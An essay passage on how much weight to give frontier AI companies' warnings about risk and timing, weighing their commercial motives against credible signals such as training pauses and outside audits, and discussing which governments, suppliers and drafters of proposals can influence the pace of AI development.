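People who say that time is running out often benefit from being believed. OpenAI's *AI policy window* repeats Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. Such a window may exist, but the idea also gives governments and businesses a reason to buy OpenAI's models soon. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who liked some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas but pointed to its executives' support for a political committee that lobbies for rules the industry prefers. Brockman was a major donor to the committee.

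Anthropic faces similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company set the pace. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, so investors apparently didn't expect it to cost the company much, though other news may have contributed.

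A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate may still be true, but people should give it less weight. Suppose a real window exists in one year out of ten, and that companies announce one in 90 percent of those years and in 30 percent of the others. An announcement then raises the chance of a real window from 10 percent to only 25 percent. That could still justify small, reversible precautions, but not a permanent transfer of power.

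Warnings deserve more weight when the people making them give something up, let outsiders check their evidence and say what would prove them wrong. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. METR's assessment of Anthropic, despite the redactions, is better evidence than either company's essays.

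### Who can use it?

Even a correct warning is of limited use to people who have no part in the decision. Turner counted barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered in Germany in January 1933, and the number who can delay a frontier model may not be much larger. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks depend on choices by the people who build it and the societies that govern it. At present the builders can act much faster than those societies.

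Many AI developers think they can't act alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a statement that Amodei and many other AI company staff signed in 2026. They asked for the technical and political means to slow automated AI research if necessary, without calling for a pause, and said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first. Developers have more power over the technology than any other group, but they were asking governments to help them use it.

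Outsiders can have influence too, particularly if they control something the companies need. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to making advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. NIH's grants gave it similar power over biologists. Voters can also change what politicians are willing to do, though usually more slowly.

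People without such power can still prepare proposals for those who have it. The German customs official who suggested Article 177 had little authority, but he had a workable idea while governments were writing the treaty. Future AI negotiators may also use whatever draft is ready, so it is worth working out beforehand who could inspect a data centre, who could order a halt and when that authority would expire.
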